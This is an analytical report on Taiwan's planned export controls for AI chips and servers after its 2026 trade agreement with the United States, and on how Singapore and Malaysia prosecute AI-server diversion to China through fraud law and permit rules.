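Taiwan's government wants its prosecutors to be able to bring charges for the export itself. It plans to add AI chips and AI servers to its list of strategic high-tech commodities (SHTC), so that exporters would need a permit to ship them to any buyer. As of early December 2026, it had not published a rule or set a starting date.

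### What Taiwan promised in the trade agreement

Taiwan and the United States signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART) on 12 February 2026. Washington has no formal diplomatic relations with Taipei, so the parties are the two offices that stand in for embassies, the American Institute in Taiwan (AIT) and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office (TECRO). Article 5.2 of AIT and TECRO's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* contains the commitments on export controls, nearly all of them on Taiwan's side:

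- Paragraph 1: Taiwan will align with the American controls "in force" and ensure that they "are not backfilled or undermined". Backfilling means selling what an American company may not.
- Paragraph 2: Taiwan "shall promulgate additional regulatory measures to prevent diversions of advanced semiconductors", advanced computing items and other critical technologies to "covered nations". American law defines these as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
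- Paragraph 3: Taiwan will align its rules with the American ones, "particularly with respect to the U.S. Foreign Direct Product Rule on semiconductors".
- Paragraph 4: Taiwan will be able to take "both administrative and criminal enforcement actions" against export control violations and smuggling.
- Paragraph 5: Taiwan will begin the legal reforms it needs for catch-all controls that serve national security in general, and for controls on intangible technology, such as a chip design sent by email.

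Paragraph 5 addresses a gap, since Taiwan's present catch-all rule is about weapons. But none of these paragraphs sets a deadline, a performance threshold or a prison term.

The agreement is probably not in force. It takes effect the day after the second side gives notice that it has completed its internal procedures, which for Taiwan include a legislative review, according to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted in *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026) that this review would be the hardest step, because two opposition parties together hold a majority and the larger one, the Kuomintang, had criticised the deal over food safety and competition from American imports. The institute thought the review might begin in March. Taiwanese officials have since cited the agreement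 as a source of commitments, but neither side appears to have announced that it has taken effect.

The chip controls don't have to wait for the legislature to approve the tariff cuts, because Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act already lets the economics ministry add goods to the SHTC list by public notice.

### From June to December 2026

Bloomberg made the plan public in June, in a report that the Taipei Times carried. People familiar with the trade talks said officials were considering curbs on AI chip sales to every customer in China, not just the companies on Taiwan's blacklist. One of these people said Taiwan had agreed to follow the American approach "directionally" and would probably set a processing-power threshold. How much of American policy Taiwan would adopt was still undecided, and senior officials on both sides had yet to approve the details.

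On 17 June the economics minister, Kung Ming-hsin, told legislators that his ministry had started to amend the relevant laws. According to TechNews, he added that the ministry could not settle the matter alone because the changes also affected the security agencies, the National Science and Technology Council and the finance ministry, which runs customs.

Kung confirmed in October that AI servers and advanced chips would go on the controlled list, which would make it a crime under the Foreign Trade Act to send them to China without permission, according to 自由時報. He explained that, because of the commitments in the ART, "some of our measures on controlled items will correspond to American ones", in the translation Tom's Hardware quoted. By saying "some", he left himself considerable room to depart from the American rules. In November Chuang reported that the ministry planned to align Taiwan's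 regulations with the foreign direct product rule, as paragraph 3 of the agreement already required.

In its statement of 6 December, the ministry was more cautious than Kung had been. It said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips", according to Hürriyet Daily News, and did not answer questions from the news agency AFP about what the expansion would involve. Stan reported that the review also covered other high-tech goods and that the ministry was discussing the plans with companies.

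| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Will AI servers and advanced chips go on the SHTC list? | Kung has confirmed the intention; the ministry is still studying the measures |
| Will unauthorised shipments to China be a crime? | Kung has confirmed the intention |
| Which chips will the rule cover? | Open; an unnamed person expected a threshold of processing power |
| Which customers will it cover? | Open; unnamed people expected all customers in China |
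| Will it follow goods after they leave Taiwan? | Open; the ministry reportedly plans to align with the foreign direct product rule |
| When will it start? | No date |

Meanwhile, the ministry has relied on persuasion. By 6 December 2026 it had held 18 sessions that year to remind companies to obey Taiwanese and foreign export rules and to check their customers, according to Dunya News' *Taiwan working with US to investigate transshipment of AI servers to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Such sessions can help an honest distributor recognise a suspicious order, but they would have done little about Flying Tiger, the reseller in the Keelung case, because its alleged organisers had a copy of the review procedure and prepared their documents to fit it.

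Kung said on 8 December that the government had tightened controls at every stage, from these sessions to customs inspections, and would severely punish illegal transshipment, according to *經濟部擬擴大高階晶片出口管制* (2026), a report by Taiwan's public broadcaster, PTS.

### Where to set the threshold

It would be easiest for Taiwan to copy the American limits on total processing performance (TPP). Any plausible limit would cover Nvidia's B300, which has a TPP of 54,000. It is harder to decide whether to cover chips near the bottom of the TPP range.

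If Taiwan copied only the main American threshold, a TPP of 4,800, a buyer could order four chips of 4,000 each without a permit. Together they would have a TPP of 16,000, slightly more than an H100. Taiwan would also need something like the lower American limit for dense chips.

A TPP limit of 4,800 also covers some consumer goods, such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games with a TPP of about 5,300. Taiwanese companies make many of the world's graphics cards, so the ministry would have to decide whether to exempt such cards or require export permits for them too.

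### China only, or every destination

Under Taiwanese law, the ministry could add the servers to the ordinary SHTC list or write a special list for China, like the ones it keeps for Iran and Russia. Goods on the ordinary list need a permit for every destination, but exporting them without one is a crime only if they go to a "restricted area".

The choice of list matters a great deal for smuggling through third countries. If the list applied only to China, an exporter who declared Osaka as the destination would apparently still need no permit. The ordinary list would require the exporter to name a Japanese end user before shipping, and officials could check whether that company had anywhere to put the machines.

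Using the ordinary list would also require permits for most of the world's AI servers, nearly all of which go to lawful customers. The existing three-year permits and waivers for companies with approved compliance programmes would ease the burden somewhat, though they would help Quanta more than a distributor with ten employees. The waiver for Japan would need some care, since eight of the Keelung servers were allegedly shipped through Japan.

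Whichever list the ministry chooses, it also has to declare China a restricted area for AI servers, and it should name Hong Kong and Macau too. The current notice restricts "mainland China", and Taiwanese law generally treats the two territories separately from the mainland, whereas American chip controls treat them much like it. If the new notice kept the term "mainland China", an exporter could declare a shipment to Hong Kong and argue that it had not gone to a restricted area.

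### After the server leaves Taiwan

"Alignment" with the foreign direct product rule could mean several things. The United States needs that rule because TSMC's factories are outside its territory. Taiwan can already regulate anything that leaves its own ports, so it does not need such a rule to control a server exported from Taoyuan.

At a minimum, Taiwan could align with the United States by controlling the same products. It could go further by attaching conditions to each permit, requiring exporters to obtain a promise against resale and report any breach they discovered. The strongest form of alignment would make it an offence under Taiwanese law for a company in Malaysia, for example, to re-export a Taiwanese server to China, as it can be under American law.

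That last version would be difficult to enforce. Taiwan has few ways to bring a Malaysian manager to court, and much less economic leverage over foreign companies than the United States has. Even a Taiwanese citizen who arranged the resale entirely from abroad might escape prosecution. Taiwan's Criminal Code applies to most offences committed by citizens abroad only if the minimum sentence is at least three years, and the export offence in Article 27 of the Foreign Trade Act has no such minimum. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if part of the scheme took place in Taiwan.

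Export permits would not cover sales inside Taiwan. Albatron's sale to Flying Tiger, for example, would not have needed one even if the servers had been listed. In July, the legislature's legal bureau proposed controls that would apply before a transaction, 台灣大紀元 reported. If these covered domestic sales of AI servers, officials could look at a buyer like Flying Tiger while the machines were still at the factory. The government would also become involved in many ordinary purchases by universities and cloud companies.

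### Two permissions for one sale

A Taiwanese permit would not replace an American licence. If Taipei approved a sale to Shenzhen and BIS did not, the exporter would still break American law by shipping. The ministry could avoid such conflicts by asking applicants for the BIS licence first. Its regulations already require the original country's approval for some imported goods, but that requirement does not cover servers made in Taiwan.

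The harder conflict arises when the American government approves a sale to China. BIS may now license sales of Nvidia's H200 to China if the chips go through the United States. Suppose a Taiwanese company ships H200s to an American laboratory, and the declared end user is a Chinese company with a BIS licence. The Taiwanese permit lists the United States as the destination, but the end user is in a restricted area. If Taiwan means to restrict all customers in China, its officials might refuse a sale that the American government has approved. They could make an exception for sales licensed by BIS, but the American government would then decide which Chinese customers may have the chips.

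### One B300 server under the old and planned rules

Suppose the ministry lists AI servers for all destinations and makes China, including Hong Kong, a restricted area for them. A distributor in Taipei has a server with eight B300 chips. The comparison covers only Taiwanese law, because the plan would not change American law.

| What the distributor does | Current rules | Planned rules, on these assumptions |
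|---|---|---|
| Ships it openly to a Shenzhen cloud company that is not on the blacklist | Ordinarily needs no permit and commits no offence | Needs a permit; up to five years in prison for shipping without one |
| Ships it to Osaka on false papers, meaning it to go on to Shenzhen | Prosecutors can charge the false papers | Prosecutors can charge the false papers and probably the export |
| Ships it honestly to a Malaysian data centre, which later resells it to Shenzhen | No offence by the distributor | Needs a permit for Malaysia, but still no offence by a distributor that had one and told the truth |
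| Sells it within Taiwan to a trader that secretly plans to send it to Shenzhen | No offence by a distributor that knows nothing of the plan | The same, but the trader commits the new offence when it exports the server |

The biggest change is in the first row, where an open sale to an ordinary Chinese company goes from lawful to criminal. None of the charges in the Keelung case could apply to such a sale.

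In the second row, prosecutors would have a simpler case. They would need to show that the server was above the threshold, that the distributor had no permit for China and that it knew where the server was going. They would not have to identify a loss to Super Micro or work out whether a false statement counts as forgery. The defence could still argue that the distributor exported the server to Japan, which is not a restricted area, and that somebody else sent it on. American regulations avoid this argument by treating goods in transit as bound for their final destination, and a similar sentence in Taiwan's rules would make the prosecutors' job easier.

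The Keelung defendants have nothing to fear from the change, because it cannot apply to past conduct.

### Five years and $92,500

The maximum penalty under Article 27 is five years in prison and a fine of NT$3 million, or about $92,500. Keelung prosecutors allege that the fugitive organiser, Chen, made $21,205,531 from 74 servers. The maximum fine is 0.4% of that sum, and less than a third of the alleged gain on one server. The servers left in at least four batches. Even if a court treated each batch as a separate offence and added up the fines, four maximum fines would total about $370,000, or 1.7% of the alleged gain.

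The fine would not deter a rational smuggler from a trade like this. Prison is a more serious threat, but the plan does not raise the maximum sentence. Forgery and breach of trust already carry up to five years, and the American maximum for a wilful export violation is 20 years. The Act itself sets the penalty, so the ministry cannot increase it by notice and would need the legislature to agree.

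The plan could still deter smugglers by making a conviction more likely, which matters most to people with careers to lose. A sales manager who now sees naming a false end user as a breach of company policy would have to see it as an export crime.

The other is confiscation. At present, a court can confiscate the money only if it connects it to forgery or breach of trust. If the export itself were the crime, the connection would be obvious. Since a reform in 2016, Taiwanese courts can in principle confiscate gross proceeds without deducting what the offender spent. The authorities held back 56 machines in the Keelung case. At about NT$14 million each, they were worth roughly $24 million, more than Chen's entire alleged gain from the other 74. Losing such a shipment is a far greater loss than a $92,500 fine, though here Chen may have left the loss to his customers or to Albatron.

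None of this affects Chen unless somebody finds him. The employees and small traders who stay in Taiwan are the most likely to go to prison, and the organiser can replace them.

### The arguments over alignment

Supporters of the plan can point out that, without it, prosecutors have obtained indictments only where somebody lied on a document or betrayed an employer. One reply, which is partly true, is that the existing offences are enough in practice because smugglers nearly always lie. But they lie mainly to satisfy Nvidia and Super Micro, whose checks exist because of American law. A seller who had made those companies no promises would have no need to lie, and so could avoid committing the existing offences.

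The trade agreement gives Taiwan a second reason. Under Article 5.4, the United States will take Taiwan's record on economic security into account when it considers favourable treatment, including tariff exceptions. USTR linked Taiwan's preferential treatment in the US semiconductor tariff investigation to the same kind of cooperation. That treatment is valuable to Taiwan because its economy depends heavily on chips.

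However, the bargain is lopsided. Taiwan "shall" align its rules, while the United States "may" take Taiwan's cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls. Article 7.4 also lets each side impose additional tariffs to protect its economic or national security, so Taiwan could do everything it promised and still face new tariffs. Security is therefore a better reason for the plan than trade, because keeping these chips from the Chinese military is in Taiwan's interest whatever the United States does about tariffs.

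**The cost to server makers** is harder to judge, because much of it comes from American rules already in force. SUN MEDIA reported that Gigabyte has held back some server orders for Southeast Asia, which accounts for 20–25% of its server business, while it waits for export licences. On 9 December 三立新聞網 reported that legislator Hsieh Yi-fong (謝衣鳳) had put the business affected by Nvidia's compliance review at NT$970 billion, about $30 billion, and complained that lawful orders were stuck as well. Kung said he did not know how long the review would last, and that the ministry would watch for cash-flow problems among suppliers. The day before, he had said that he had not heard of any delayed shipments, at least from the American side.

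Taiwan's own permits would add to this. Industry insiders told the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News that the ban was "bound to increase corporate compliance costs", a remark that Global Times' *Taiwan region reportedly mulls new chip sales ban on Chinese mainland* (2026) repeated with approval. But Jason Chen (陳俊聖), chairman of the Taiwanese computer maker Acer, told PTS that American supervision had never relaxed and that companies which already check their customers would notice little difference. He is probably right about large companies. An ordinary application takes three working days, and American law already forbids most such sales to China, so the plan would end few lawful ones.

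Small mistakes could still be expensive, because a permit office that fell a month behind would hold up the industries producing most of Taiwan's growth. The government expects the economy to grow by 13.28% in 2026, its fastest rate in 48 years. For 2027, the Industrial Technology Research Institute forecasts 19.9% growth in the output of electronics and information products but only about 1% in chemicals and consumer goods, PTS reported.

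The risk of retaliation from Beijing is a more serious objection. A mainland analyst told Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that Taiwan's leaders were offering the chip industry to Washington as a "certificate of loyalty" and risked turning Taiwan into a "hollowed-out island". The analyst, as quoted, does not explain how banning sales that American law already prohibits would hollow out the industry. If anything, the agreement's push for Taiwanese companies to build factories in the United States is better evidence for that fear.

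China has practical ways to respond. In April 2026 it introduced anti-sanctions rules that apply beyond its borders and allow retaliation against countries that cut off important products. Wu Chia-hsun (吳佳勳) of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that Taiwanese engineers living in cities such as Shanghai could face enforcement action or be barred from leaving, SUN MEDIA reported. Beijing could also target Taiwan's sales to China, more than 80% of which are chips and parts for information and communications products. Taiwan's plan would not affect most of these goods.

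In July 2025, a month after Taiwan blacklisted Huawei and SMIC, China banned exports of dual-use goods to eight Taiwanese companies and institutions, mostly in defence. If this was retaliation, it was limited. China also needs Taiwan's other chips, which gives it a reason for restraint. But Beijing can now blame Washington for the loss of AI servers, and a Taiwanese ban would make Taipei responsible as well.

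The plan's dependence on American rules may cause the most trouble in the long run. In less than two years, Washington has reversed its policies on the H20 and on worldwide licensing, and opened a route for the H200. Its November 2026 rule on overseas data centres, the subject of DIGITIMES's *美國封鎖中國遠端AI算力 BIS新規將星馬5國列為高轉運風險* (2026), took effect within days. Taiwan's last revision of its product lists took effect 86 days after it was proposed.

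If Taiwan is slow to match a change in US rules, the delay does little harm when Washington has tightened them, because American law still covers the shipment. But when Washington has loosened them, a Taiwanese exporter could go to prison for a sale that the United States allows.

To solve this, Taiwan could write a threshold into its own notice, with a quick procedure for changing it and an exemption for sales that BIS has licensed. That would be safer than adopting every American change automatically, which paragraph 1 of the agreement might encourage by referring to controls "in force". Automatic adoption would let a foreign agency decide what is a crime in Taiwan, and the courts might object. In 2010 Taiwan's Constitutional Court struck down part of the smuggling law because it let the cabinet choose the prohibited goods without clear enough limits.

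## What makes a transshipment hub, and how Singapore and Malaysia police theirs

An export permit from Taiwan would do little to keep a server from reaching China once it had left for a country where the papers named a plausible buyer. The authorities along the route would then have to catch it. Singapore charges people with fraud when they lie about who will use a server, and Malaysia requires a permit to send one onward.

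### What makes a place useful for diversion

A transshipment hub is a place that much trade passes through on its way elsewhere. This can make it hard to tell where goods end up, partly because of the volume. Singapore's port handled more than 40 million standard twenty-foot containers in 2024, most of them bound for somewhere else. Customs officers can open only a tiny share of them, and the 74 servers in the Keelung case would fit into a few.

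Most hubs also have free trade zones. These are fenced areas, usually beside a port or airport, where companies can unload, store, repack and forward goods without paying duty or completing full import formalities. The zones save honest traders money and time, but smugglers can also use them to change labels and write new shipping papers with less scrutiny from officials.

Easy company registration helps make a place a transshipment hub. In Singapore, anyone who pays a modest fee and has a locally resident director, who can be hired, can usually register a company within a day or so. The new company can then place orders from a respectable address.

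Smugglers can more easily pass off AI servers as meant for local use where local demand is high. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and has approved 117 data centre projects. An order of 64 servers would attract attention in a country with no large data centres, but it looks ordinary in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore.

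Finally, many governments have weak powers over goods in transit. The cargo never legally enters the country, so officials may receive only a short description of it, and their export law may apply only to items on a list. Holding up a container on suspicion also annoys the shipping lines that the port depends on.

Governments want all of these things except the weak powers over goods in transit. Singapore could not give up its trade volume or its quick company registration without ruining its economy, and Malaysia does not want fewer data centres. They can still police what people say about the goods, or extend those powers.

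### Where the invoice goes and where the goods go

For trade in general, Singapore is both a shipping hub, where goods are sent, and a billing hub, where invoices are sent. For Nvidia's sales, it is overwhelmingly a billing hub. Nvidia attributed 22% of its global chip revenue to Singapore, but only 1% of the chips were used there, according to 2025 figures in Tham's *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (2026). If both percentages refer to the same total, about 95% of what Nvidia billed to Singapore went somewhere else.

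That can have an innocent explanation, since a multinational may buy through a Singapore office and have the hardware delivered to a data centre in another country. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026), a minister, Tan See Leng, told Singapore's parliament in February 2025 that physical deliveries to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue and went mainly to large companies and the government.

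These figures cover Nvidia's sales to its own customers, so they do not measure how many AI servers pass through Singapore. When Dell or Super Micro puts Nvidia chips in a server and sells it to a company in Singapore, the server maker records the sale. The servers in Singapore's fraud case came from such server makers.

The distinction matters for policing because the records of a sale and the cargo can be in different countries. Suppose a company in Singapore buys 64 servers from a Taiwanese manufacturer and has them flown straight from Taoyuan to Kuala Lumpur, and the servers then go on to Shenzhen. Singapore's police can get the contract, the bank records and the emails in which the buyer named a false end user, but they have no cargo to inspect. Malaysian customs officers can open the crates, but they may never see the contract.

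### Singapore's law and other countries' controls

Singapore's Strategic Goods (Control) Act has been in force since 2003, and Singapore Customs administers it. Traders need a permit to export goods on the strategic goods list and, in some cases, to transship them, carry them in transit or broker their sale between two other countries. A catch-all rule covers unlisted goods if the trader knows or has reason to suspect that they are meant for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles to carry them. The maximum penalty for a first offence is two years in prison and a fine of S$100,000 or three times the value of the goods, whichever is greater.

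Singapore's list of strategic goods follows the lists of the international groups that coordinate export controls. The United States set its thresholds for AI chips on its own, so a high TPP does not by itself make a server a strategic good in Singapore. The Act therefore does little to police AI servers unless a machine meets one of the older limits or the trader has reason to suspect it is meant for a weapons programme.

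The government has also ruled out enforcing the American thresholds directly. Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Unilateral controls are those a country adopts by itself, unlike United Nations sanctions, which Singapore enforces. The ministry still expects companies to take unilateral controls into account, and does not condone using Singapore to get around them "through fraud or dishonest practices".

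Singapore's government expects companies to respect American export law but does not legally require it, so a company that openly ignores that law may commit no offence there. To bring a case over such exports, Singapore's prosecutors need to show that someone lied. This position is easier to defend than it may look in Washington, since China has export controls of its own, and a country that enforced one partner's unilateral rules would have trouble refusing to enforce the other's.

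### The fraud case of February 2025

An anonymous tip-off led Singapore's authorities to a suspected server fraud. On 26 February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation* (2025). Prosecutors charged three men the next day. Two weeks later, they told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

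Singapore's home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, described the route at a press conference on 3 March 2025. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia, but he did not know whether they had stayed there. He said the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and that if somebody made false statements in Singapore about their final destination, "that's an offence under Singapore laws" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025).

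The case has grown since then. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) sets out the accusations against the first four people, and AsiaOne reported the charges against a fifth, Shi Bingzhe, on 13 November 2026. Three of the accused were senior officers of the Aperia Group, a group of three Singapore companies.

| Defendant | Alleged part | Charges |
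|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Officer of the Aperia Group; helped to deceive server suppliers | 8 of fraud, 3 of money laundering |
| Aaron Woon | The same | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Jenny Lim | The same | 8 of fraud, 1 of money laundering |
| Li Ming | Controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life; lied to Super Micro about its plans for the servers | 2 of fraud, 1 of fraudulent trading, 2 others |
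| Shi Bingzhe | Ran or helped to run two companies that acquired 917 servers from Aperia | 41, one for each transaction |

Prosecutors have also charged six companies: the three in the Aperia Group, Luxuriate Your Life, and Shi's two companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. AsiaOne's account of the charges against Shi is inconsistent. It refers at one point to consenting to fraud, but the maximum penalty it gives for each charge, ten years in prison and a fine of S$500,000, is the maximum for money laundering.

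At eight chips each, 917 servers would hold 7,336 chips, about 12 times as many as were in the servers that allegedly reached China in the Keelung case. At around $400,000 per server, they would have cost about $370 million. That is close to the $390 million that prosecutors mentioned in 2025, so the two figures may largely cover the same servers, although the police have not said so.

Police have seized about S$1 million in bank accounts and frozen a house worth about S$55 million (roughly $43 million), which Wei allegedly bought partly with S$38 million from the fraud. The first four defendants had not entered pleas by 1 July 2026, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026), and no verdict had been reported by early December.

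The alleged lie has changed over time. In March 2025 Shanmugam spoke of inaccurate declarations to Singapore's agencies about where the servers were going. Chua's *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (2025) describes an intermediate version, in which Wei and Woon allegedly told Super Micro, falsely, that the servers would go only to the authorised recipient. Under the charges of July 2026, the victims are Dell, Super Micro and Asus, and the false statement is that an Aperia company would be the end user.

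This makes the case easier to prove. Prosecutors can point to the 917 servers that Aperia allegedly passed to two other companies as evidence that it was not the end user. To prove that somebody lied about the destination, they would have to trace the servers beyond Malaysia, and Shanmugam had admitted that "we have no visibility beyond our borders". They would still have to prove that the defendants were dishonest when they made the statements, but they may not need to prove that any server reached China.

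Fraud by false representation also suits such cases better than the offences available in Taiwan. Section 424B of Singapore's Penal Code carries up to 20 years in prison, four times the maximum for forgery or breach of trust in Taiwan. It is one of a group of fraud offences that focus on the dishonest statement, so a supplier that was paid in full can still be the victim. Flying Tiger's end-user statement, which Keelung prosecutors have to fit into laws about documents and disloyal employees, would be an obvious case of this offence in Singapore.

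Suppliers check end users because of American law, so Singapore indirectly protects the American controls, but only against people who lie to get around them.

### The Megaspeed investigation

The February 2025 inquiry also covered Megaspeed International, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Police and customs suspected false declarations about server purchases. The home affairs ministry said the servers had gone through Singapore to Malaysia "without entering the Singapore market", and that the police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere.

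The United States had been investigating for longer. Its Commerce Department opened a case in 2024 and requested Nvidia's records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). On 24 June 2025 BIS carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with the company's consent. Singapore's government says it did not know of the American interest until then. The two governments had apparently been looking into the same company for about four months without sharing information.

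Police interviewed Alice Huang, one of Megaspeed's controllers and its former chief executive, on the day of the check and took her passport. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence that she had committed an offence over the declarations, but found that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role. She received a stern warning. She got her passport back on 26 February and left the same day, and Singapore has barred her from returning. Koh's *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police* (2026) attributes the lack of evidence partly to the limited information Singapore had received from the United States and elsewhere.

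The main gap was Super Micro's records. Singapore's police wanted them, but the ministry says the company gave "limited cooperation". The police raised this with American officials in July 2025 and have repeated the request to the Justice Department and the FBI several times since September, with little result. American prosecutors were building their own case around Super Micro sales, which might explain some of the reluctance, though neither government has said so. Super Micro's position is also awkward because it is an alleged victim in the Aperia case.

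Singapore is still investigating the company Megaspeed and six people. None of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began, so even strong evidence might not lead to a trial soon.

BIS needed less proof. On 23 November 2026 it announced that it was adding Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, as Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026) reported. BIS will presume that any application to supply them should be refused. It cited a significant risk of the companies "being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026), which notes that BIS does not claim in the rule that any diversion took place. Such a listing does not replace a conviction, but it can cut off a company's supply while the police are still waiting for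 documents.

### Malaysia's permit rule

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 requires permits to export, transship or carry in transit the items on its Strategic Items List. On 14 July 2025 the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) extended the requirement, with immediate effect, to "high-performance AI chips of US origin", which were not on the list. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that the change was meant to close a gap while the ministry considered adding the chips to the list.

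MITI relied on Section 12 of the Act, a catch-all provision. MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025) says a person must notify the authorities at least 30 days before exporting, transshipping or bringing in transit an unlisted item if they know or have reasonable grounds to suspect a problem with its use. The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) describes the problem as misuse or use for "restricted activities", which the Act defines mainly in terms of weapons of mass destruction.

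MITI's announcement says that *all* exports, transshipments and transits of these chips need a permit, but the section it cites applies only when the trader knows or suspects something. A company sending an AI server from Malaysia to a hospital in Thailand would need a permit according to the announcement, but probably not under the section itself. Customs officials' actions since then suggest that they favour the broader reading. Adding the chips to the Strategic Items List would remove the ambiguity, because listed items need a permit regardless of what the trader suspects.

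The term "US origin" is also unclear. Under ordinary customs rules, Nvidia chips and servers made in Taiwan could well count as Taiwanese. The permit rule would miss most of the trade if it used origin in that sense, so MITI presumably means American designs, or goods that American export law covers, though a defence lawyer could dispute that reading.

The 30-day notice is demanding for goods in transit. A container may spend only a few days in a Malaysian port, so its owner would have to notify the authorities long before the ship arrived, often before it had left the previous port. This gives honest shippers a good reason to choose another route, while smugglers can evade the requirement by describing the servers as something else.

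### Seizures and missing records

In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport seized 72 servers, which they valued at RM52.9 million. The paperwork described the servers as "computer components". They were bound for another destination in Asia, and shipping them there would have required a permit, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). The valuation comes to about $180,000 per server, less than half the price of a B300 server in Taiwan, so probably either the servers held older or weaker chips or their declared value was too low.

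Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report from October, appears to describe a second case. The servers had come from one Asian country, were bound for another, and were falsely declared as electric components.

Both seizures involved false papers, so they show that Malaysia will use its permit rule against disguised shipments, but not whether it would stop an accurately described server. They are also little help in estimating how much gets through, because customs officers can count only the shipments they find.

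Malaysia has had more trouble establishing what happened to chips that entered the country openly. Three of the companies on the American list with Megaspeed, including Speedmatrix, are in Malaysia. MITI said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or Speedmatrix and was working with customs to find out whether chips they had imported had since left the country, and if so, whether legally, according to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026). A few days later, The Star's *Miti, Customs probing whether semiconductor chips were legally re-exported via Malaysia* (2026) reported that the inquiry also covered chips that had only passed through the country.

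In March 2025, Singapore asked Malaysia where the servers in Singapore's fraud case had gone. Twenty months later, Malaysian officials were still trying to answer a similar question about Megaspeed's servers.

One reason is that the permit rule covers only goods leaving or passing through Malaysia, so a data centre importing servers for its own use doesn't need a permit. Customs has the importer's declaration, but tariff codes don't distinguish AI servers from many other computers. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that his government had asked the United States for the names of importers. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) quotes him wondering how Washington expected Malaysia to enforce the rules "if we don't even know who are importing these chips".

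The complaint is fair, but BIS may not have a full list either. Until 19 November 2026 most sellers did not have to apply for an American licence to ship AI chips to Malaysia. Nvidia and the server makers know more, though their records would depend on what their customers had told them. Malaysia could collect the information itself by requiring importers to register AI servers and report where they install them.

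### Responses to the American licence requirement

Singapore's government responded cautiously to the American rule of November 2026, which put Singapore and Malaysia under a licence requirement. Two ministries said they were studying the measure, consulting affected companies and discussing "trusted access" with American officials, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). They did not publicly dispute BIS's view that Singapore posed a higher risk of diversion, but Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that Singapore takes its international reputation seriously.

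Tham reported that Prime Minister Lawrence Wong expected some effect on transshipment, which he thought Singapore could manage, but worried more about the chips that companies in Singapore use. If the United States had concerns about those chips, his government could help American officials check them, as it had at Megaspeed. On 17 November Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, met the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, and they agreed to work on practical arrangements for continued access.

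Wong's offer makes sense for a place where only 1% of Nvidia's chips are used, because inspectors could visit a large share of the data centres that have them. It would not help much with servers that a Singapore company buys and sends elsewhere. For those, BIS needs documents from Singapore and access to a building in another country.

Malaysia has more hardware at stake. Even before BIS published the rule, banking executives said about half of the financing deals for planned data centres had stalled, according to Teoh's *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (2026). Johari said on 18 November that operators should comply. He also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule treats data centres that serve third parties, according to The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*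 (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) adds that the government planned to notify all 117 approved projects once it officially received the requirements. After BIS listed the Megaspeed companies, Malaysia ordered those projects not to host them, lease them capacity or do business with them.

That order goes further than anything Singapore has announced. Malaysia is telling companies in the country to avoid businesses that a foreign government has blacklisted, which comes close to enforcing that government's unilateral controls.

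On 1 December, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim accepted the American rule for American firms but rejected restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). The News International reported that he promised to enforce export laws to protect Malaysia's RM233 billion semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not let Washington bar Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia. A Chinese company can build a data centre in Johor with Malaysia's approval, but sellers need an American licence to supply it with AI chips, and BIS can refuse one without Malaysia's consent.

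### One honest shipment through both ports

Fraud law works best in a billing hub, because prosecutors need a false statement with some connection to their country and can find one in contracts and emails, even if the goods never enter the country. In a shipping hub, a permit rule works better, since officials can enforce it by stopping the goods without knowing who deceived whom. Singapore's use of fraud law and Malaysia's permit rule each suit that country's part of the trade, but neither covers all of it.

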